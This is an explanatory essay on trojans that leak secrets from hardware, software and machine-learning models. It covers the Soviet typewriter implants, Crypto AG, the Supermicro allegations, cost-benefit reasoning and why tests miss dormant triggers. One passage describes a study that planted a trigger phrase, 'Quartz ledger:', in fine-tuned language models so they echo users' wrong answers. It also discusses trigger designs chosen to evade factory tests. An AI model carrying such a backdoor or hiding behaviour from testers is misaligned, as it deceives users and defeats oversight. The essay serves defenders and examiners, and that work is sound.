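# Trojans that leak secrets from working hardware, software and machine-learning models

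## The parts of a secret-leaking trojan

A secret-leaking trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a device, program or trained machine-learning model that passes secrets to an adversary while the system keeps working normally. For example, someone could alter a login program so that it still accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, but also writes each password to a file that an outsider can read. An administrator who tested the program only by logging in would not detect the change.

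The trojan in that program has four parts. The trigger is the condition that switches the hidden behaviour on. Some trojans have no trigger. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, a classification of tampered chips, separates trojans that run as soon as the chip is powered on from those that start after a certain time, at a certain temperature or on a particular input. The altered login program could copy every password, only those of administrators, or none until next March. Until its trigger condition is met, a trojan is dormant, and the component behaves exactly as a clean one would.

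The payload is what the trojan does once it is active, in this case copying the password. The channel is the path the secret leaves by. Here it is a file, but it could also be network traffic, a radio signal or the text that a language model writes. Some channels were not built for the purpose. A side channel is information that a device gives off simply by operating, for example when its power use varies with the data it handles. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) defines a covert channel as a communication path that the system's designers did not intend. It adds that the covert channel a trojan uses is probably an oversight, whereas the trojan itself is malicious. An examiner who finds no suspicious transmitter has therefore not ruled out a channel, since the adversary may be using one that was already there.

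The fourth part is the person who collects the secret. That person needs access to the channel's output, which means an account on the same machine for the password file, or an antenna nearby for a radio signal. Descriptions of trojans tend to focus on the other three parts, but the secret reaches nobody unless a collector has this access.

### Where the name comes from

The term entered the security literature through *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force. Anderson credited the attack to Daniel Edwards, a member of the study's panel who worked at the National Security Agency. The report's example, the first trojan in the literature, was designed to leak secrets. It was a program so useful that a computer's operators would adopt it even though they had no control over who wrote it. A text editor would be ideal, since it has to open users'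 files anyway. While opening a file, it could record names and passwords, or copy the file to a place where the intruder could fetch it.

The archive that holds *Oral history interview with Daniel J. Edwards* (Edwards, 2013) also credits Edwards with bringing the term into computer security, but the phrase was in print slightly earlier. *History of chown semantics* (Walden, 2014) reproduces a page of the first Unix manual, dated 3 November 1971, on the command for changing a file's owner. Some Unix programs run with the rights of their owner rather than those of whoever starts them. If a user could write such a program and then transfer it to a colleague, it would act with the colleague's rights. The manual page gives this as the reason for forbidding the transfer, since otherwise one could create "Trojan Horses able to misuse other's files". The page does not give the phrase's origin, so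 Edwards may still have coined it, but some programmers were evidently using it before the Air Force panel began work in February 1972.

Later writers have redefined the term many times, but most keep the idea of borrowed rights. Landwehr and colleagues define a Trojan horse as a program that poses as a useful service and exploits rights that its user has and its author lacks. The *trojan horse* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise mentions hidden functions that exploit a user's legitimate authorizations. In 1991, Bishop's *An Overview of Computer Viruses in a Research Environment* explained that this works so well because an operating system cannot distinguish the actions a user intended from those the user did not. A login program has permission to handle passwords, and an encryption chip has to hold the key, so neither breaks an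 access rule when it does something extra with what it already has.

### Bugs, viruses, backdoors and spyware

NIST defines "malicious logic" as hardware, firmware or software that someone has put into a system for a harmful purpose. The term covers trojans and several things that people confuse with them. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether someone intended the harm, whether the thing spreads by itself, and whether the host still works.

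Intent separates a trojan from a bug. On an early time-sharing system at MIT, two administrators once edited the password file and the message of the day at the same time. The editor always gave its temporary file the same name, so the two files got mixed up, and everyone who logged in saw everyone's passwords. Landwehr and colleagues, who documented 50 security flaws, reserve "bug" for accidental flaws like this one because accidental and deliberate flaws need different remedies. Code review and testing may work well against accidents, but against people who plant flaws, the money may be better spent on trustworthy programmers and on testers who play the attacker. The researchers also expected that examiners could usually tell the two kinds apart, since nobody writes a Trojan horse by accident. That seems right for the login program, whose copying routine has no innocent use. It seems less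 reliable for a missing check, since a malicious programmer can omit one on purpose and later call it a mistake.

A trojan differs from a virus in how it spreads, though the distinction is not entirely clear. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a virus as self-replicating code that inserts copies of itself into other programs, and a worm as a program that runs independently and copies itself to other machines. A trojan doesn't need to copy itself, because it goes wherever people install or ship the component that contains it. But Landwehr and colleagues class a virus as a trojan that replicates, and Bishop reported a running dispute over whether a virus is a trojan or only something that can carry one. This dispute matters less to an examiner than the number of copies. A virus leaves many, which gives scanners known samples to look for, while a trojan may exist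 in a single product, or in a single unit of it.

Backdoors are harder to distinguish from trojans. NIST's *backdoor* entry covers any undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, whereas a leaking trojan sends information out. A backdoor need not be malicious, and a remote maintenance feature can amount to one. In machine learning the two words have nearly the same meaning. In NIST's *trojan* entry, written for that field, "trojan" and "backdoor pattern" are interchangeable, and "backdoor" there means any hidden behaviour that only someone who knows the trigger can use.

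Spyware has the same purpose as a secret-leaking trojan. Most of the definitions in NIST's *spyware* entry describe software that someone secretly installs to gather information about people, and one describes a program embedded in an application that periodically reports home. The embedded kind is a secret-leaking trojan. The ordinary kind is a separate program that the owner doesn't rely on, so the owner can delete it and lose nothing, whereas an owner who finds a trojan in the login program still needs a way to log in.

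### Leaking, sabotage and access

Many famous trojans do not leak secrets. The AIDS trojan of 1989 sabotaged personal computers. It counted how many times a computer had started up, and at the ninetieth start it hid the directories and encrypted the file names on the main drive, which made the machine unusable. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a trojan that granted access. He altered a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into something a machine can run, so that whenever it compiled the login program it added a fixed secret password that would work alongside the user's own. As Bishop recounts, the compiler also reinserted the alteration whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then restore the original source code, and anyone who read it would have concluded that the compiler was safe.

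These two cases matter to a study of leaks mainly for their triggers. The first trojan was triggered by a count of startups. The second was triggered when the compiler processed one particular program among the thousands it might be given, and then again when someone entered the secret password. A tester who started the computer twenty times, or compiled twenty other programs, would have seen nothing wrong.

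A trojan's purpose also affects what its victim can hope to notice. Sabotage ends in an event, and an adversary who uses secret access may leave a record, but a leak may never produce an event on the victim's side. A leak does need a channel, which sabotage does not, so the examiner has one more place to look. Trust-Hub lists leaking information as one of several effects a tampered chip can have, along with changed function, poorer performance and denial of service. The purposes can overlap, since someone who gets in through a secret password can then read whatever is inside.

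### Passwords, keys, chips and models

A well-built system stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. At login, the program hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. To recover the passwords, someone who steals the stored file has to guess them and hash each guess. But the login program briefly holds the password in plain form before hashing it, and a trojan at that point can copy it, however carefully the hashes are stored.

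A cryptographic key is a secret number that a cipher uses to turn readable text into ciphertext and, in the common symmetric kind of cipher, back again. The cipher is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key. An attacker who lacks the key can try every possible one, which Shirey calls brute force, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An adversary who has the key and a recording of the encrypted traffic can read everything in it that the key protected. The decryption happens on the adversary's own computer, so the people whose traffic it is see no sign of it. Systems that change keys often expose less with each theft. Keys are also so small that even channels too slow for ordinary use can leak them. At one bit a minute, a 128-bit key would take a little over two hours to leak, whereas a gigabyte of documents would take some 15,000 years.

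Chip designers start from a specification and describe the chip's behaviour in terms of registers and signals. Software tools turn this description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, the drawing from which a factory makes the masks that pattern the silicon. The factory, or foundry, often belongs to another company. Testing and packaging follow. Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2019), in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, list three ways a trojan can enter a chip: through an untrusted foundry, through the original designer (perhaps under government pressure, or working with subverted design tools), or through the ready-made circuit blocks that designers buy from other firms. Trust-Hub adds the testing stage, where an adversary could manipulate the tests to keep a trojan hidden. Someone with access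 to the register-level description can rewrite any function of the chip, while someone at the layout stage can fit a few extra gates into empty space on the silicon. The buyer receives a sealed package and cannot read the circuit inside as one reads source code.

A neural network's weights determine its behaviour. Training adjusts these millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs come close to the wanted ones. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, often private. In poisoning, an adversary slips chosen examples into either kind of training to teach the model hidden behaviour. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. A fraction of the training examples began with a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:"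 and had a target answer that agreed with the user's mistake. The resulting model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but when the phrase comes first, it follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time. The share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears is called the activation rate. This payload is harmless and reveals no secret, but the trigger works as it would in a model that leaked one. The phrase appears in no line of code, and a tester would have to guess it to find it.

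A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program connects it to tools such as a mailbox, a file store or a command line. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input. An agent can therefore encounter secrets that were never in its training data, and it could leak them through any tool that reaches the outside world.

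### The examiner's questions

Somebody who has to decide whether to rely on a component can take the matter in this order.

1. Who would want this secret, and could they have reached the component? Those who could include everyone in its supply chain, meaning all the people who design, make, ship or update it before it reaches its user. For many secrets there is an easier way to steal them, and the inquiry can stop there.
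2. What could wake a trojan? For the login program it might be a date or a user name, for a chip a temperature, for a model a phrase. Testing helps only to the extent that the tests are likely to hit on it.
3. What could carry the secret out, and who would be at the other end? The answer depends heavily on size, since a key fits through channels that a customer database does not.
4. What can the examiner inspect? Source code is easier to read than a compiled program, and either is easier than silicon or weights. Much depends on having a clean reference, a copy known to be untampered, to compare with the suspect one.
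5. What can the examiner block? Keeping a program from passing on what it handles is an old difficulty, which Butler Lampson named the confinement problem in 1973. Even a partial answer is useful, because it also works against a trojan that inspection has missed. If the login program cannot write to any file that outsiders can read, the copied passwords stay where they are.

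## Why an adversary would choose a trojan, and when not

An adversary can usually get a secret without tampering with anything, because people reuse passwords, leave known flaws unrepaired and sometimes sell what they know. A trojan takes more preparation, so it makes sense only for an adversary who has access to the component and gains something that ordinary theft would not give. Both conditions held for the implants that the Soviet Union hid in American typewriters during the Cold War, a case that is unusually well documented.

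### The Moscow typewriters

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence used implants in IBM Selectric typewriters to collect text from the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad, now St Petersburg. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found the implants and later published a history of the case, *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012). Typewriters made good targets because staff typed documents before anyone encrypted them for transmission. Copying the text at the keyboard bypassed the embassy's cipher machines, just as copying a password inside a login program bypasses hashing.

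Most typewriters of the period had a separate metal arm for each letter, but a Selectric had a single ball with all the characters on its surface. Pressing a key moved some combination of six small metal parts, which determined how far the ball tilted and turned before it struck the ribbon. Each part either moved or stayed still, so every keystroke already produced a six-bit code, and the implant only had to detect it.

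Soviet technicians replaced the six parts with copies made of non-magnetic metal, each with a strong magnet in its tip. The tips sat next to an aluminium bar that ran along the keyboard. The technicians replaced this bar with a hollow one containing electronics, including six magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. When a part moved, the magnetometer opposite it detected the change in the magnetic field through the aluminium.

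The electronics then reduced each keystroke to four bits and stored it. After every eight keystrokes, a transmitter sent the 32 stored bits in one short radio burst. A page of 1,500 letters would take about 190 bursts and come to some 750 bytes. Four bits can distinguish only 16 characters, far fewer than the keyboard had, so some characters must have shared a code. Maneki reports that NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets probably recovered the text. Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, guesses in its technical reconstruction *IBM Selectric Bug* that the most common letters each had their own code and the rarer ones shared codes. Someone decoding the text who had to choose between "cu" and "uc" would then pick "cu", which is more common in English.

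The implant registered nothing when the ball did not move, so it missed the space bar, shift, tab and backspace, as well as the hyphen, which sat at the ball's resting position. Crypto Museum works out that "(room A-23)" would have come through as "8rooma239", even before the reduction to four bits. Soviet readers could still have followed a diplomat's argument, but could not have relied on every figure.

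The bursts went out at around 30, 60 or 90 MHz, in the same band as Soviet television stations, whose strong signals hid the weak bursts. An operator outside the building could switch an implant on and off by remote control, so the radio command was part of the trigger, and an implant waiting for it was dormant. The people collecting the signals sat in a listening post nearby. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney, and American intelligence never worked out what it was for. Crypto Museum says the antenna suited 60 and 90 MHz and thinks it relayed the early implants' signals to the listening post.

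The NSA counted 16 implanted machines in five successive designs, three powered by batteries and two by mains. By Maneki's shipping dates, only six of the 16 had arrived by the end of 1977 and the other ten came in 1982 or later, so the operation had fewer than half of these machines for most of its eight years. If each machine worked from the month of its delivery until the summer of 1984, they gave the Soviets about 60 machine-years of typing.

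### How the implants came to light

The Americans had a chance to find the implants in 1978, when a technician examined typewriters in the Moscow embassy. He assumed that any modification would involve the power supply, so he X-rayed only the switch, the start capacitor and the motor, and found nothing. Maneki's explanation is that the implants of the time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. By her own dates, however, the first mains-powered implant went to Moscow in November 1977. The implants in the other three machines there ran on batteries, so her explanation covers most of what the technician could have found, and he may never have examined the mains-powered one.

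In August 1983 the NSA learned from an ally that the ally had found a Soviet implant in its own embassy's equipment. Maneki doesn't name the ally, but Crypto Museum, relying on a Russian press article, identifies it as France and the device as a teleprinter. The implant was so well made that the NSA's analysts thought its components must have required a large modern industry. They assumed that there were others, because nobody sets up that kind of production for a single unit.

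President Reagan approved a plan in February 1984, and over the next few months the NSA replaced the embassy's electronic equipment and flew about 11 tons of the old machines home. A team of about 25 people X-rayed them and compared each image with that of a clean machine. They began with the cipher equipment, where many of them expected to find an implant. On the evening of 23 July, a technician who had moved on to the typewriters noticed an extra coil on a power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits packed into the metal bar.

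The coil was part of a mains-powered design. Six years earlier, an inspector had learned nothing from the power parts, and this inspector would have learned nothing from a battery-powered implant. He put the find down to luck. Of the 44 typewriters that came back from Moscow, six had implants. The NSA then trained inspectors, who found seven more in the embassy and three in Leningrad.

### What the implants gave that ordinary theft would not

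The implants copied each document as embassy staff typed it, in one case for more than seven years, whereas a burglar could have photographed only the files that existed that night. Continuing access is more useful when the secrets change quickly. Diplomats write new correspondence every day, so continuing access to it is far more useful than a single theft. Stealing a cryptographic key once is enough until the owner changes it.

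Human spies can also provide a continuing supply of secrets. In a note, Maneki mentions the Walker spy ring, a group of former US Navy men who sold secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968 to 1985. They reportedly helped the Soviets decipher more than a million naval messages. The ring lasted roughly twice as long as the typewriters and needed no custom electronics. Unlike the typewriters, it depended on people who were willing to spy and who might be caught or change their minds.

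The second advantage is that the victim keeps trusting the device. Someone who notices a theft changes the locks and passwords, but the embassy's staff noticed nothing and went on typing. A thief with a stolen password may also go unnoticed for a long time, but loses access when the owner changes it. A trojan in the login program would copy the new password too. Outsiders could have taken a hint from the Soviet Union's own practice, which was to forbid its staff to use electric typewriters for classified work and to send manual ones to its embassies by diplomatic pouch.

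Remote control also let the operators silence the implants, and Maneki thinks they could have done so whenever a search team was in the area. The bursts also ended too quickly for the inspectors' radio analysers, some of which dated from the 1950s, and the circuits filtered out the echoes that one type of electronics detector looks for. These protections only worked against equipment that the Soviets knew about. Newer analysers, which could add up energy over time, might have caught a transmission if the typewriter was in use and the analyser was tuned to the right band. Switching off an implant also didn't hide it from an X-ray of the right part.

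NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour, and Crypto Museum estimates that the job would take under an hour including unpacking and repacking. The implants were harder to develop. They used custom integrated circuits and a kind of memory that the NSA's engineers had never seen, and the Soviets kept redesigning them. A trojan of this kind has a high fixed cost and a low cost per copy, so it suits an adversary with many targets or a few very valuable ones.

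Deniability is a weaker reason to choose a trojan. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) tried to find out when each machine had arrived, which office it had stood in and who had used it, but failed, largely because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. There was no sign that any American had been involved, so the Americans had no agent to arrest and question. Yet nobody doubted which government was responsible, since the tampering had most likely happened at Soviet customs. A hollow bar with six magnetometers in it was also clearly deliberate. An adversary who cares about deniability might do better with an accidental flaw already in the product, which would look like a mistake if someone found it.

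The last advantage is that a trojan can reach its victim through the supply chain. The typewriters travelled to Moscow as ordinary office freight, and the adversary tampered with them before the victim unpacked them. Paul Karger and Roger Schell foresaw a broader version of this in 1974, when they tested the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recall predicting that professionals would come to prefer planting malicious software in what others distribute. They expected foreign intelligence services to do it first and commercial attackers to follow. To show that it could work, they planted a harmless trap door in Multics, and the manufacturer shipped it to the Pentagon.

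By 2002 they considered the prediction confirmed, citing the viruses, worms and trojans then common on the internet. This evidence supports only part of the prediction. An emailed virus shows that attackers like malicious software, but not that professionals prefer to tamper with a product their victims already trust. Better evidence for that comes from a company that sold cipher machines.

### Crypto AG

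Crypto AG was a Swiss firm that made encryption machines for governments. On 12 June 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly became its equal owners. According to Crypto Museum, whose staff advised the journalists who exposed the operation in 2020, the CIA became sole owner on 30 June 1994. It kept the firm until 2018.

The two services rigged the machines so that they could read what customers encrypted. More than 120 countries bought the machines, according to the German broadcaster DW. The customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and several South American governments, the defence news site SpaceWar reported from a classified CIA history. According to the same history, roughly 40% of the foreign messages that American codebreakers read in the 1980s came from the machines. About 90% of the BND's diplomatic reporting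 came from them.

This operation was far larger than the one using typewriters, mainly because it didn't need its own channel for leaking secrets. Each typewriter needed a transmitter, and the Soviets needed a listening post close enough to pick up its signal. A Crypto AG machine needed neither, because its customers sent the encrypted messages themselves, over radio and cable links that intelligence services were already recording. Customers also had no clean machine to compare with a suspect one, because the weakness was built into the product.

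Ownership also gave better cover than customs did. Switzerland was neutral, and a customer who suspected the machines had to suspect the whole company. But the operation could reach only governments that trusted the company enough to buy from it. According to the Washington Post's account of the CIA history, the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, so the operation missed the two governments whose messages the CIA most wanted to read.

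The same account shows how hard it is to use a source like this without endangering it. In April 1986 Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by publicly describing messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used the same machines and grew suspicious of its own. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, who had not known about the operation, and held him for nine months. Despite the publicity after his release, the CIA kept running the company for another quarter of a century.

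### The case against a trojan

Most adversaries cannot plant a trojan because they cannot reach the component. The Soviet Union controlled the customs post through which the typewriters passed, and the CIA and the BND could afford to buy a company. A criminal who wants a firm's payroll passwords has neither advantage. Even the Soviets had only partial control over where their implants ended up, because the embassy decided which typewriter went to which desk. They may have had some way to steer implants to sensitive desks. The NSA could find only 50 replacements for the embassy's 250 typewriters, and it used them in the most sensitive areas. About 14% of the machines they replaced had implants, compared with about 3.5% of the remaining 200 or so. Crypto Museum suggests that the KGB could identify typewriters meant for sensitive work by their extra shielding against stray radio emissions.

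A trojan's owner loses more from discovery than an ordinary thief does. If a company finds that someone has stolen a password, it changes that password, and the thief can try another. The discovery of one bugged typewriter ended the use of all 16 within months. The designs shared features such as the hollow bar and the magnetic tips, so an inspector who had seen one knew how to look for the rest. The technique had taken years to develop, and the NSA learned how it worked by taking the implant apart. The agency then briefed allied governments on it and began to pay more attention to equipment that handles unencrypted text.

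The more copies of a trojan are in use, the more likely it is that somebody finds it. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner of any one copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the trojan in a given year. With 16 copies in use, the chance that somebody finds it that year is about 0.16%. With 100,000 copies, it is over 99.99%. Crypto AG's weakened machines were still used all over the world for decades, probably because each customer had a very small chance of finding the weakness, which lay in the design of the cipher and looked like the manufacturer's normal product.

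Collecting the secret carries further risks. Someone may detect the transmitter, or the antenna or network address that receives the secret. Others may also find the leak and use it, although in some designs public-key cryptography can give the trojan's owner exclusive access.

Ordinary methods are cheap by comparison. A phishing email, which tricks someone into revealing a password, costs almost nothing, and the attacker can send it from another country. Accidental flaws in widely used software are common, and an attacker can use one without having to plant it. Failure also does the attacker less harm, because a failed phishing attempt exposes a technique that everybody already knows.

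### The Supermicro dispute

Very few trojans inside commercial chips have been publicly confirmed. The best-known allegation of tampered commercial hardware concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that sells servers and the circuit boards inside them, and remains unproven.

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added a chip about the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro boards at factories in China. According to the report, nearly 30 companies had received such boards, including Amazon and Apple, and the chip could help an intruder take control of a server. Bloomberg cited 17 people, almost all anonymous. Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt Amazon's and Apple's denials. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware specialist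 whom the article quoted by name, said afterwards that he was uneasy about the story because it closely resembled hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporter. An investigations firm that Supermicro hired tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware.

Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account with different claims in February 2021, citing more than 50 people. It reported that in 2010 the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending information about its networks to China, because of code hidden in the chips that handled startup. It also reported that the FBI had later warned several companies about extra chips on Supermicro boards. Supermicro rejected the account, and no government agency publicly confirmed it.

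The 2018 report deserves more doubt than the 2021 one. Anyone with a circuit board and a clean reference can look for an extra component. If nearly 30 companies received such boards, somebody should have been able to produce one, but nobody has done so in public in the eight years since. The 2021 claims are harder to dismiss on those grounds, because they concern a government that might have kept its findings secret, as the NSA did with the typewriters until the press found out. But being hard to refute doesn't make an unverifiable claim better evidence. Even if Bloomberg was right on every point, the 2018 case would be a chip added to a board, which is much easier to arrange than a change inside a chip that another company designed.

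Confirmed cases of trojans inside chips may be scarce because adversaries have easier options, or because the trojans are hard to find. Many people would have a chance to notice a trojan in a chip that sells by the million, so the lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that such trojans are rare. It is much weaker evidence against trojans in a few units meant for one customer, such as the typewriters bugged by the Soviets, which went undetected for about eight years.

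### What attackers relied on in 2026

The NCSC, the British government's technical authority on cyber security, published its annual review on 3 November 2026. In the year to the end of August, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still used known vulnerabilities, weak credentials or social engineering, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote-access service, as ITPro reported in *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

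The finding about states matters most here because states are the adversaries best able to plant a trojan. Another techUK summary, *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), reports that even state-linked intrusions often used flaws that already had a patch. An intelligence service that can get in through an unpatched server has little reason to spend years on an implant.

On 24 November the agency published a warning about attackers who use AI agents to search for ways in, and reported a marked rise in such attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, NCSC, 2026). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and established good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat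 From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the agents mostly found default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, rather than published software flaws. Automated searching strengthens the case against trojans, because it makes existing weaknesses easier to find.

These figures cannot show how many trojans exist, because they count only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a good trojan goes unnoticed. Even a reported incident may involve a trojan that the category doesn't reveal. In a case of "misuse of a valid account", for example, the intruder could have got the password through a trojan. But the figures do show what a defender should fix first. An adversary is unlikely to need a trojan against an organisation with default passwords on its servers.

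### Criminals, insiders and states

A rough calculation shows how the same considerations lead adversaries to different choices. Let *p* be the chance that a method works, *v* the value of the secrets it yields per month, *m* the number of months it keeps yielding them, and *c* the cost, including the expected penalty for being caught. The expected gain is then *p* × *v* × *m* − *c*. The figures below, in thousands of dollars, are invented for illustration.

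| Adversary and method | *p* | *v* | *m* | *c* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, phishing one company | 10% | 50 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Criminal, trojan aimed at one company | 10% | 50 | 2 | 100 | −90 |
| Insider, copying files | 90% | 100 | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| Insider, trojan | 60% | 100 | 2 | 100 | 20 |
| State, using a known flaw | 50% | 1,000 | 6 | 200 | 2,800 |
| State, trojan | 30% | 1,000 | 60 | 5,000 | 13,000 |

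On these figures, the criminal should send the phishing email, because a trojan aimed at a single company would have to last 21 months before it did better. But if one trojan can reach many companies for the same cost, it does better than phishing them all once there are 15. At 100 companies, it brings in 900, compared with 300 from phishing. This is why criminals use trojans when they can hide them in something widely shared, as they did in the 2026 thefts through tampered software packages.

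An insider, such as an employee with access to the source code, doesn't need to break in. The obstacle is the risk of punishment, because only a few people could have made the change and an investigator can question all of them. Copying files is better if the insider wants something that exists today, such as a customer list. If the secrets keep changing, a trojan is better once it has lasted three months.

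The trojan comes out well ahead for the state, but only because it is assumed to last 60 months. It needs to last more than 26 months to beat the known flaw. The typewriter that reached Moscow in October 1976 lasted about 93 months, while the four that arrived in January 1984 lasted about six. Finding the trojan in half the time would reduce the state's expected gain by 9,000, compared with 5,000 for doubling the trojan's cost.

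## Why ordinary tests do not wake a dormant trojan

In that calculation, the state's trojan was worth planting only if it stayed hidden for more than two years while the victim used the component every day and perhaps tested it. A trigger makes this possible, because a test can expose the hidden behaviour only if it happens to meet the trigger condition.

### What can switch a trojan on

The simplest trigger is a rare value. The trojan compares what it receives with a stored value and acts only when the two match. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) collects 17 backdoors to test a detection tool, and most of them work this way. In ProFTPD, a program for serving files, attackers added a secret command that gave whoever sent it full control of the machine.

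A trigger can also be a sequence or a count, as in the AIDS trojan, which counted startups. *A Novel Tampering Attack on AES Cores with Hardware Trojans* (Jain and Guin, 2020) describes a key-leaking trojan for an encryption chip. Its counter goes up each time a rare input pattern arrives and resets to zero if the next input is different. The payload runs only after several matches in a row, so a test that applies the pattern only once does not activate it.

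A date can trigger a trojan without any message from the attacker, because the component's own clock supplies it. Other trojans need an outside signal, like the radio command that switched the bugs in the Moscow typewriters on and off. A trojan can also respond to a feature of the victim's environment, such as the type of computer or how someone started the program. If the test laboratory lacks that feature, the trojan stays dormant however many tests the laboratory runs.

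The hardest trigger to test for is a message that only the trojan's owner can sign. A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a public key, which can't produce signatures. The trojan contains the public key, so an examiner who takes it apart learns exactly what it checks but still can't produce a message that would wake it.

### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Suppose the trigger is one particular value of *k* bits and each test tries a random value. There are 2ᵏ possible values, so a single test misses with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. *N* independent tests all miss with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴺ, and the chance that at least one of them hits is

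1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴺ

When *N* is much smaller than 2ᵏ, this is very close to *N* divided by 2ᵏ.

| Trigger length | Possible values | Chance after a billion tests | Chance after a year at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | practically certain | practically certain |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 21% | practically certain |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 18 billion | 0.17% |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 3.4 × 10²⁹ | 1 in 10²² |

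At a billion tests a second, a tester would have an even chance of hitting a 32-bit trigger in about three seconds and a 64-bit one in about 400 years. A 128-bit trigger would take around 7 × 10²¹ years, too long for faster computers to help. Testing can also be much slower. If a login takes 0.3 seconds and the tester tries one at a time, they can make about 105 million attempts in a year, which gives them a 2.4% chance of hitting even a 32-bit trigger.

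The formula assumes that the tester would notice a hit. Automated testing tools usually look for crashes, and a well-made trojan doesn't crash the program. A test login on the password-copying program, for example, can activate the trojan and still pass. The chance of finding a trojan is therefore the chance of activating it multiplied by the chance of noticing the activation.

### Aiming the tests

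Real testers can do much better than random guessing because the adversary has to put the trigger where ordinary use won't set it off, usually in a part of the component that few people use. Testers can measure which parts the existing tests never reach and concentrate on those.

Experiments with the ROSA tool show that the choice of starting inputs can determine whether a test triggers a backdoor. ROSA uses a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs by making small changes to earlier ones and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. Kokkonis and colleagues ran the tool ten times on each backdoor, for eight hours at a time. One backdoor, in the web server of a Belkin router, responded to a secret web address. The fuzzer never triggered it when starting from standard web requests, but succeeded in seven of ten runs when starting from bare requests that contained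 only an address, once in under 18 minutes. The bare requests worked better because more of the fuzzer's changes fell on the address.

Some fuzzers track which code a program runs and split the comparison of a long value into comparisons of single bytes. A guess with the correct first byte then reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and moves on to the second byte. A 64-bit value has eight bytes with 256 possibilities each, so finding it takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A long trigger is therefore poorly protected if the program contains it in plain form. This method does not help when the program checks a signature, because a nearly correct signature fails in the same way as a random one.

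ROSA also checks whether an input has triggered a backdoor. For each new input, it finds an earlier one that took nearly the same path through the program, and compares the kinds of requests that the two runs made to the operating system. Two wrong passwords should get the same reaction, so if one of them starts a command shell, the tool reports it. With the help of the special starting inputs for the Belkin router, ROSA found all 17 backdoors. Successful runs took an hour and a half on average. In the 24 runs out of 180 that failed, the fuzzer had never produced the trigger. These results are for backdoors that make the program do something extra. If a secret leaks inside output that the program produces anyway, the examiner has to study that output.

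Targeted tests also help find trojans that count matches before activating. Suppose a trojan needs the same 16-bit pattern four times in a row. Random tests have about the same chance of producing that as of hitting a specific 64-bit value. A tester who sends every 16-bit value 1,000 times in succession needs only 66 million tests, and would also catch a counter that needed several hundred matches. Date triggers are even easier to find, because ten years contain only about 3,650 days and a tester can set the clock forward.

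A dishonest factory that knows the tests can design a trojan to stay dormant during them. Jain and Guin assume that the factory has the manufacturer's test patterns, since factories often run those tests themselves, and that it picks a trigger which none of the patterns sets off. The tests are designed to find manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, so passing them is weak evidence that no circuits were added. Passing tests that the factory has never seen is stronger evidence.

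### Triggers that are too common

A short trigger is a problem for the trojan's owner too, because ordinary use can set it off by accident. A service that received a million random values a day would receive any given 16-bit value about 15 times a day. People's input isn't random, which can make accidental triggering more likely. One of the authentic backdoors in the ROSA collection opened a command shell with full control of the server whenever a user name contained the characters ":)", which somebody could easily type as an innocent smiley. The fuzzer found this backdoor in all ten runs, in under six minutes on average.

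How likely an accidental activation is to expose the trojan depends on the payload. An unexpected command shell is easy to notice. An accidental leak may go unnoticed, but it uses the channel more often than the attacker intended, which gives a network monitor more traffic to detect.

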